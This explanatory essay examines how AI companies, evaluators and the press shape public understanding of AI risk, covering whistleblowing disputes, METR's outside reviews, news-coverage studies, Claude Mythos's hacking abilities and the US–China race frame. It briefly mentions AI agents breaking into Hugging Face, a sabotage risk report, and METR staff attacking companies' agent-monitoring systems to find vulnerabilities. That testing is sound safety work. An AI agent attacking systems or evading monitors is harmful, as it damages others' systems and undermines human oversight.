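Employees who tell the public more can lose their jobs and, in some cases, money. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the terms. The next month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which mostly cover illegal conduct, protected them too little because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

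OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, revived the dispute in October 2026. On 1 October, the company first said that they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later, the three denied this in an open letter to the company's safety committees. They wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

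*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) includes accounts from both the researchers and OpenAI. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust, but gave no further details.

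The two accounts may both be true, since a researcher could share something useful for safety and still break a rule about confidential material. Whether OpenAI was right to fire them depends on what they shared, what the rule was and whether the company enforces it as strictly against other staff, and outsiders know none of this. Even without knowing who was right, staff may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Mills still found her two dozen sources the following month, but they spoke to her anonymously.

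A stock-market listing also affects how openly a company and its staff discuss risks. Anthropic's shares began trading in New York on 19 November, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day before its value fell towards $1 trillion. American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks, which encourages some candour. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But staff who own shares can lose money if their warnings frighten investors. Several employees of leading AI companies told Mills that their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become.

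A stock market listing also gives outsiders a reason to distrust whatever a company publishes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's workforce study because it appeared shortly before the expected listing. The study's unflattering findings included a fall in the junior share of new technical hires from 27% to 9%, but an investor might take that figure as proof that the product works.

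### Who takes the job

Many staff had strong beliefs about AI before they saw any confidential evidence. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, according to several former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. People who think AI is a passing fad seldom apply to a company like this, so its staff's opinions would have been unusual from the start.

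Colleagues can reinforce the views they already share. VandeHei and Allen describe an Anthropic employee who spends nights and weekends with other enthusiasts, discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. It is hard to say how much such conversations add to what the employee learns at work. To find out, a company could ask new recruits for their forecasts about AI in their first week and again a year later, then compare the changes with those of similar engineers elsewhere.

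People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about what to do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic's founders and its harshest critics in the safety movement began with similar fears. The founders concluded that careful people should build the technology first, while many of the critics want nobody to build it yet.

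### Are the makers more certain or less?

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people most confident in the official figures for missile accuracy were those who supported the programme and relied on the figures but had no part in producing them. The engineers who produced the figures had doubts because they knew how many assumptions had gone into them. Critics of the programme, including supporters of rival weapons such as bombers, also had doubts, and pointed out that test flights did not follow the polar routes of a real war. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty dips and then rises again with distance from the people who produce the knowledge.

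Anthropic's August risk report fits this pattern. The people closest to the data hedged their estimate in both directions, while the public read only that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. An investor or customer who trusted the company would have come away more certain than its own analysts were. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations who had seen it remained significantly unsure how to put it together.

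The finding that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may not count against MacKenzie's idea, because it measures how many of them agreed rather than how certain they were. Each of those employees could have thought the discovery only 60% likely and still said they expected it. Most of the company's 5,000 staff also do not train or test models, and MacKenzie would have placed a salesperson who believes in the product in the trough. To test his idea properly, researchers would need to ask for probabilities and compare the people who train models with colleagues in other departments, customers and critics.

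The certainty trough probably doesn't always hold. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, argued in 2005 that people who build models can become too attached to them to see their faults, and that scientists who work nearby may judge them better. An engineer who has spent a year on an AI model's safety training might likewise trust it too much. For AI, the certainty trough is most convincing as an account of how well anyone understands existing models. It is less useful for questions about the distant future, where nobody has special knowledge.

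### Is talk of danger a sales pitch?

Some outsiders think AI companies talk about danger because it makes their product sound powerful. Cade Diehm, head of research at the World Ethical Data Foundation, calls fearmongering "a well-oiled feature of the AI business model" in an opinion piece for Raconteur. In his view, it keeps money coming in and distracts people from high costs, brittle infrastructure and the concentration of power. Diehm also dismisses language models as "statistical parrots". That description is hard to reconcile with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

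On the speed of AI research, Anthropic's private report in August was more worrying than its public one. If companies were inventing the danger for effect, we would expect the reverse. This is only one case, and it concerns how fast AI is advancing rather than how much harm it will do, but outsiders rarely get such evidence. Anthropic also publishes research that makes its chief executive's warnings about jobs look less urgent. Its study of two million conversations with Claude found that AI was mostly helping people do their work, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

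Warnings from researchers who resign are hard to explain as marketing. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months as a researcher there, and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science (alignment is the effort to make AI act as people intend) replied that AI could kill humanity, and put the chance of this happening within a decade at over 10%. By the next afternoon, several members of Congress were calling for regulation, and Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses beating China, said that AI needed guardrails. VandeHei and Allen describe the labs as "in full panic" about losing control of the politics. Coxon later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company listed its shares.

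In his reply to Calvin, Amodei lists cautious decisions that he says were commercially costly, including delaying the release of a model called Mythos, aggressively blocking biological questions, and supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed pre-training, the first stage of building a model, to improve security. Calvin's counterexamples include deals for $500 billion of computing power, the end of a promise to slow down or stop alone if the company could not show that its models were safe, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei calls the computing deals ordinary business and defends the change to the promise as necessary flexibility, but accepts that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

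Warnings about AI have not stopped people from buying it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold. Diehm would predict faster growth at a company so well known for its warnings, but Anthropic could also be growing faster simply because programmers like Claude, and we can't tell from the revenue figures which explanation is right.

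Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls his strategy a "race to the top": Anthropic tries to raise standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He believes this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Anyone who accepts that argument has a safety reason for almost every profitable decision, including building a more powerful model. Amodei may be sincere, but outsiders can learn little about his motives from decisions that serve both safety and profit. They learn more when the two conflict, as when a company delays a release.

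### Letting outsiders look

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators examine unpublished evidence. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) later allowed METR to run tests on models they used internally, and to read the reasoning those models wrote out, for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published.

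On one of these visits, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. A pair from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack corrected what journalists had reported about the agents' motives. Without outside access, nobody beyond Anthropic would know that its private estimate of the speed-up was close to twofold.

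Published risk reports help because they commit a company to an argument that others can criticize. In its May 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the answers were weak evidence of the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that such surveys rarely get accurate answers easily. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on material Anthropic had not published, so an ordinary reader could not have checked most of the other evidence.

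The companies control all this access, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. METR took no payment for its November study, which removes one conflict of interest, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Evaluators also rely on what staff are willing to tell them, and Korbak's account of his dismissal may make staff less willing to speak frankly.

Whistleblower laws could make staff less dependent on their employers' goodwill. SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of the 2024 letter by protecting some employees who report a serious danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. However, it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. It protects their reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those to METR or a reporter.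 The best-known warnings of autumn 2026 reached the public by other routes. Coxon resigned before he spoke out, and Mills's sources withheld their names.

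## What do news organisations choose to report about AI?

Many more news stories about AI begin with an announcement than with a leak or resignation, though leaks and resignations produce some of the best-known ones. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute in Oxford studied British coverage in 2018 and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement, as Nielsen recounts in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. They called this "an industry-led debate". Later researchers have found a more mixed picture, partly because they studied different newspapers and years, and partly because they counted different things.

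### From announcement to headline

People who produce a technical result usually describe it at length. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model card, which sets out the model's test results and risks, filled 244 pages. A reporter with a deadline that afternoon could hardly have read it all, let alone checked it. Anthropic's shorter announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described three of the thousands of software flaws the company said Mythos had found. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That detail is easy to understand and repeat, and the company had chosen it before most journalists began work.

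Journalists then decide whether the result is news. They tend to favour events that are new, involve conflict or prominent people, or produce a clear winner. Mythos was newsworthy by these criteria. Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling, its partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and the story involved a conflict between attackers and defenders. Many technical results are less newsworthy, such as a model beating its predecessor on four tests and tying with it on six.

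Lüders, Promies and colleagues point out in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* that journalists covering AI often lack the training, experience and resources to investigate it themselves, so they depend on experts. Earlier research that they review found that journalists chose experts largely for being reliable, prominent and concise. Journalists have even fewer experts to choose from when a model is unreleased, because few people outside the company and its partners have used it. One sceptic, quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, complained that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos and that nobody had made clear what part humans had played in its results.

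Editors choose which section a story runs in and often write its headline. The section affects which questions a reporter asks, because a business editor will want to know who stands to make money, while a science editor will want to know how the researchers measured the result. According to Nielsen, researchers in Canada found that newsrooms treated AI more as business news than as science or technology news, and that the established media quoted very few critics.

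Other organisations then repeat the story, often without saying where the claims came from. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states as fact that Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The claim came from Anthropic, which was withholding the details of many of the flaws until they were fixed. Some repetition is just reprinting. *Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026) collected a year of articles about AI in Danish companies and found 498 separate articles and 83 duplicates, which were about one in seven of the total.

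### Who gets to speak

Journalists supply most of the interpretations of AI in their articles themselves. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) analysed 1,588 articles from eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, published in the two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Trained coders recorded who offered each interpretation of AI. Journalists supplied 62.6%, people from business 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Of the six frames defined in the study, the most common presented AI as progress and the least common was ethics.

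Among sources other than journalists, business supplied about 36% of the interpretations and science about 31%. Brennen's team had found that industry supplied a third of the sources in British articles, almost twice as many as universities. Business had a similar share in both studies, but the gap between business and science was much smaller in the later one. This may not be a trend, because the two teams counted differently and their studies have only one of the four countries in common.

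Lüders and colleagues also found a near-balance between business and science after ChatGPT's release, with each accounting for 30% of the 1,247 speakers quoted on language models. They studied 905 articles from ten German newspapers, published between November 2022 and April 2024. Most speakers appeared only once, while Elon Musk appeared most often, with 33 quotes, followed by OpenAI's Sam Altman with 32.

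The balance looks different when the speakers are sorted by expertise. Of the 730 people with some relevant expertise, 41% knew how to build AI products, and most of these worked for AI or software companies. Another 25% offered ethical judgements. Only about 20% studied how the technology works or what its limits are. Many of the scientists were therefore commenting on AI's consequences rather than its workings. Readers would have found many people able to question whether a chatbot belongs in schools, but fewer able to judge independently whether it could do what its maker claimed. These shares are tentative because a single coder sorted the speakers, and a second coder's check on their type of expertise showed only moderate agreement.

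News articles about AI tend to be more positive when they quote people with a stake in the product. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product discussed, 46% of those that also quoted someone without a stake, and 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. University researchers describing their own systems counted as having a stake, and they too were noticeably more positive about them.

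The subject of an article could explain much of the difference in tone, so quoting one more source would not necessarily make a favourable article critical. A report on a product launch naturally quotes the developer and describes the benefits, whereas a report on police misuse of face recognition may do neither. Journalists can also resist a one-sided set of sources. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the *New York Times* still stressed drawbacks, because the reporters raised the objections themselves, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*. Both percentages rest on small numbers, as there were only 52 such articles across all three papers.

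Coverage also influences whom readers hold responsible. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* wrote most often about generative AI's effects on society and the economy. The two newspapers assigned responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. In Entman's terms, assigning responsibility is the part of a frame that supplies a cause and a remedy. The emphasis on society probably leads readers to think about rules and institutions before how one person uses a chatbot.

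### Uncritical or cautious?

Nielsen concludes that news coverage of AI mostly follows industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. He draws on the British and Canadian research and on a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage evaluated AI positively and emphasised economics. Vicsek and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the three American newspapers were cautious. Few articles made grand promises, more described AI as a disappointment, and about 90% concentrated on the present.

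The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Vicsek and colleagues call the coverage cautious because it made modest claims, even though more articles stressed benefits (46%) than costs (37%). Nielsen calls coverage uncritical because reporters believed what companies told them. A report can be both cautious and uncritical, for example when a reporter takes a company's word that its new software will save accountants an hour a week.

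Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of outlet.

| Outlet and period | Mostly positive | Mostly negative |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post*, 2021–22 | 29% | 50% |
| *New York Times*, 2021–22 | 38% | 43% |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 2021–22 | 58% | 27% |
| Danish national news media, 2025 | 38% | 34% |
| Danish trade press, 2025 | 54% | 11% |

Vicsek and colleagues took almost half their articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, which wrote about AI more than the other two newspapers. If each newspaper had counted equally, 42% of the coverage would have been mostly positive and 40% mostly negative. Vestergaard and colleagues found a similar divide in Denmark, where the trade press wrote about AI as a route to growth and national media gave more space to employees and regulation. The Danish study's overall result, 47% positive and 21% negative, depends heavily on how many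 trade magazines it included.

What newspapers report about AI also changes over time. The American articles date from a lull between two waves of enthusiasm. Only five of the 208 mentioned fears of massive job losses, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, covers 300 articles that the same three newspapers published two years later. By then, work and automation was one of eight main frames, and the articles regularly mentioned fears of disinformation, job losses and human extinction.

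Sober coverage can still be inaccurate. In 2021 and 2022 these newspapers often told readers that AI was falling short of what had been promised and that they should expect gradual change. ChatGPT was released five months after the last article in the sample. The reporters may have described the products of the day fairly, but readers who relied on their articles to predict the next few years would have been badly surprised. These studies can establish whether coverage was favourable but not whether it was accurate, because none of them compared it with later events.

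Finally, findings about what newspapers report depend on how researchers code the articles. Zai and colleagues analysed their newspapers twice, first with human readers and then with software that groups words into topics and estimates their sentiment. On progress and on economic consequences, the human readers found mostly favourable positions, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. The software could not identify who held which position. It also ranked politicians as the leading voices, with 33% of the total against 3% in the human count, because newspapers often name politicians without reporting their views on AI.

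Human coders also have trouble judging tone. The three Danish journalists first tried a five-point scale from strongly positive to strongly negative, and all three agreed on only a quarter of their trial articles. They agreed more often after switching to a three-point scale, though they tested it on the same articles. They also judged tone from headlines and subheadings alone, so a sceptical article with a glowing headline would have counted as positive.

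In the study by Vestergaard and colleagues, a good part of the apparent criticism of AI was criticism of companies that weren't using it. They classed 78% of the 27 articles about companies that had adopted little or no AI as negative, and these negative articles make up about a fifth of all the negative articles in the study. They note that the coverage largely portrays such companies as slow or threatened. One headline they give as an example of negative coverage is "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry", which criticises builders for using too little automation.

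### Models that act and models that think

News organisations also choose how human to make AI sound. "ChatGPT wrote the essay" presents the model as an agent, and "ChatGPT believes the essay is good" implies that it has a mind. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) examined 1,631 articles centred on large language models, drawn from 18,032 English-language articles that 15 outlets around the world published between 2022 and 2024. Of the 1,631 articles, 45.5% presented the technology as an agent. Only 8.8% credited it with something like thought, and none with feelings.

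The rate varied between outlets but not between regions. The *New York Times*, Singapore's *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP used the language of thought more than the others, which suggests that editorial habits matter more than national culture. Graves-Sandriman found that a "Human-Like" frame appeared in news about generative AI but not in news about big data, an earlier technology that journalists had described as vast. That is compatible with the 8.8% figure, because the frame could be distinctive to news about generative AI and still be uncommon there.

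Nguyen and Wischnewski found that reporters used human-like language about AI for several purposes, though critics often treat it as free advertising. Some repeated a company's description, and others used it as shorthand, much as people say that a thermostat "wants" the room warmer. A few used it to attack chatbots, calling them "bullshitters". Journalists seldom directly challenged the idea that AI is human-like. About 6% of the sentences with a model as their subject denied that the model could do something.

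These figures describe the chatbots of 2022 to 2024. Writing that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is hardly a metaphor. The early reports were wrong about the agents' motives. For today's systems, verbs of action are often the most accurate, but claims about motives need evidence that usually only the company has.

The same study found that coverage concentrated on one famous product. ChatGPT appeared in 82.5% of the articles about language models, Google's Gemini (or Bard, its earlier name) in 15.7% and Claude in 2.5%. Many readers will have formed their idea of AI from reports about a single product.

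### Claude Mythos Preview

Coverage of Anthropic's Mythos model may have overstated what it could do. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws within weeks and had written many of the related exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack, without human steering. The company gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and promised up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair their software first.

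Retellings merged the two skills into a general ability to hack. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman says Mythos can hack "anything from power grids to water systems". Anthropic's announcement mentions power grids among the things that depend on software, but does not report an attack on one.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and reported its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It found "a step up" over earlier models in a field that was already advancing fast, with significant improvement on multi-stage simulated attacks. Quinn, a reporter for the technology site Digit, opened his account of the same tests with "The jury is still out" and emphasized that AISI could not determine whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Both accounts are fair to the evidence, though AISI put more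 emphasis on how much the model had improved.

Nine weeks after the announcement, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, gave a fuller answer by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In one of AISI's simulations, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. A journalist could truthfully report either that Mythos usually failed or that it was the only model to succeed.

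Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations had also begun spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that moves data between computers, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite human researchers. Both may be right, since other AI tools had searched curl before Mythos did.

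Some of the public argument over Mythos was about two different models, an early version and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to partners in April. People who saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 were sometimes looking at results for the early version, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

On this evidence, journalists were right to report a leap in writing exploits, but nobody could show the equal leap in finding flaws that some reported. Rob Wiblin, who presented an alarmed explainer video for 80,000 Hours days after the announcement, put the chance that people had overstated Mythos at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* Bregman complains instead that the story got too little attention, writing that no major news site put Mythos on its front page on the day of the announcement. That is hard to verify because news sites change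 by the hour. Coverage could also have had both faults, since a newspaper can give a story too little space and still exaggerate it.

### The report that 95% of AI projects fail

AI sceptics often cite a 2025 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as showing that 95% of companies' AI pilots (trial projects) bring no measurable return. Bregman objects that this gets the report backwards, because the 95% includes the 80% of companies that had never run a pilot. He credits the point to Wiblin, who compared the claim to saying that 95% of people on a dating app have failing marriages when most have never been on a date.

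By Bregman's figures, about 80 of every 100 companies never tried tools built for a particular business task, 15 tried them without measurable success and five succeeded. About 25% of the companies that tried therefore succeeded, five times the rate the headline implied. Companies had much more success with general chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Bregman, the report found that almost all workers at the companies used such chatbots regularly.

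A "measurable return" is also a narrow test. The successful companies had succeeded within six months, which is a short time to reorganise work around a new tool. Benefits also don't always show up in the accounts. In a survey by the business organisation Dansk Erhverv that Vestergaard and colleagues cite, 73% of member companies using AI said it had made them more efficient, but only 27% said it had directly raised revenue or earnings. The second figure is close to the 25% in the MIT report, though the two surveys asked different questions. A journalist could use the same Danish data to write that AI works for three-quarters of companies or that it fails to pay off for three-quarters of them.

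The 95% figure was attractive to newsrooms because it was simple and surprising, carried the name of a famous university, and contradicted powerful companies. Bregman goes too far in the other direction when he says that setbacks like these prove nothing. Any company about to buy an AI system should want to know that three in four pilots had produced no measurable results after six months.

Coverage of Mythos and of the MIT report's 95% figure pushed readers towards opposite beliefs about AI, but the mistakes were similar. Coverage of Mythos left out which hacking skill the tests measured, and coverage of the MIT report left out which companies were included in the total, though a reporter could have explained either in a sentence.

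### What journalists could change

Vestergaard and colleagues, who are journalists and a journalism teacher, make four proposals, none of which they have tested. They want reporters to quote more kinds of people, including employees, customers, trade unions and companies that have rejected AI. They also want newsrooms to check whether AI projects did what companies promised, to report on tasks for which AI is a poor choice, and to hold public discussions between managers and staff. The second proposal addresses a gap in the Danish coverage, where a third of articles dealt mainly with companies' strategies and market position and 12% with costs, productivity and financial results.

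The most popular remedy is for reporters to quote a wider range of people. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* argues that when reporters keep quoting similar people, they amplify some voices and marginalise others, and the same narratives come to dominate. The best evidence for this remedy comes from Vicsek and colleagues, who found that 71% of stories quoting only people with a stake were mostly positive, compared with 46% of stories that also quoted others. Wider sourcing may not have caused this difference in tone, and a less positive article is not necessarily more accurate.

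The right extra source depends on the claim. Employees can tell a reporter whether a new system has made their jobs easier, but they can't judge whether Mythos is seven months ahead of a trend. A critic who has never used the model can't either, and quoting one adds balance but little information. For technical claims, organisations that have tested the model themselves, such as AISI, are more useful, although their results may arrive days or weeks after the first headlines.

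That delay makes follow-up reporting valuable. Wiblin publicly reconsidered his own explainer, and Platformer corrected its account of the Hugging Face attack, giving their audiences better information than the first reports had. It is unclear whether the corrections reached the people who saw the originals, and none of the content studies examined readers. A newspaper could test how the missing context affects readers by giving some the 95% story as it first circulated and others a version that mentions the companies that never tried, then asking both groups how often AI projects fail.

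## How did the race with China become a leading story about AI?

The race frame presents AI development as a contest between the United States and China, which gives news editors a story with conflict and a clear winner. In Entman's terms, the frame includes a problem (falling behind) and a culprit (the rival), but no particular remedy. Since 2017, people have used it to argue for military spending, trade restrictions, lighter regulation and, most recently, a cautious slowdown.

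The fullest history of the race frame comes from its critics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Transformer's editor, and argues that AI companies promoted the story because it served their interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded two of the research organisations that the article credits with shaping President Biden's China policy, so the article does little to flatter its funder. It still argues for one side, and the documents it quotes are better evidence than its judgement of people's motives.

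### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed immediately, and a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the new contest to the space race. That year OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. One official later concluded that the claim about China was a sales pitch.

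Technology companies soon found that they could also use the story to argue against regulation. In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about privacy because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg told them that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". If Congress restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, he said, American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors that had different rules. The race frame let him present Facebook's problem as a national one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that his notes for the hearing also included a planned reply to any proposal to break up Facebook, which was that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies.

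The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, gave the idea of an AI race with China official backing in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the tech industry. It warned that the United States was not ready for the competition, and recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but this was well short of a fivefold increase.

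In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department justified the controls mainly by citing China's military use of computing. Some of the people behind the controls were also thinking about the longer term. Transformer, drawing on a report in *WIRED*, traces the controls to a few officials who had overlapped at a Georgetown University research centre and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

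ChatGPT appeared a month later, and three ideas became popular among US policymakers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Anyone who accepts all three has a strong reason to slow the other side's progress as well as speed up their own.

### The Senate hearings and SB 1047

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages by theme and found three beliefs that recurred among industry witnesses and senators: AI would bring tremendous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies were building it in line with the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

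William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators to balance concerns about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia AI, warned the senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. Zuckerberg warned in his testimony that China had looser rules than America, while Gupta used China as an example of too many rules, but both concluded that Congress should be careful about regulating American companies.

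The study is good evidence that the race frame was present at these hearings, but weaker evidence of how common it was or who introduced it. Leach chose representative passages without counting how often each theme occurred, and reports no check by a second coder. In the text, Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 people, eight of them as "tech industry" and five more as partly or formerly in it. Leach writes that senators took up the link between AI and American values after industry had laid it out. But in the study's own examples, Coons spoke about China at the first hearing, while Dally and Gupta testified at the third and fifth, so senators may have brought the idea with them.

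The argument also entered state politics in the same period. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, so the campaign's warnings about China may not have been the deciding factor.

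### DeepSeek and the $6 million figure

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several well-known tests. Within a week, its free chatbot was the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store. Many news outlets ran headlines saying that a Chinese start-up had built a rival to the best American models for less than $6 million.

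That figure came from a technical report DeepSeek had published in December about V3, the earlier model it then built R1 on. DeepSeek calculated that training V3 had used 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. It said in the report that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. DeepSeek later put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

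Both numbers can be accurate, because one is the cost of a single training run and the other covers most of what the company needed to attempt it. Journalists were wrong to compare DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions American companies were spending in total. Even Abiri, a critic of the race frame, writes that DeepSeek matched o1 for $6 million where American competitors had spent about $100 million, though he adds that the full cost was probably much higher. That January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. By that comparison, DeepSeek's final run was several times cheaper, which was impressive for a company with limited access to chips but much less startling than the headlines suggested.

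On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors feared that if a good model needed so few chips, AI companies would buy fewer of them. The cost figure had been public for a month, so it cannot have caused the panic by itself. The panic came only after R1's release, the app's popularity and a weekend of alarmed commentary. The fear proved premature, as Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion that July.

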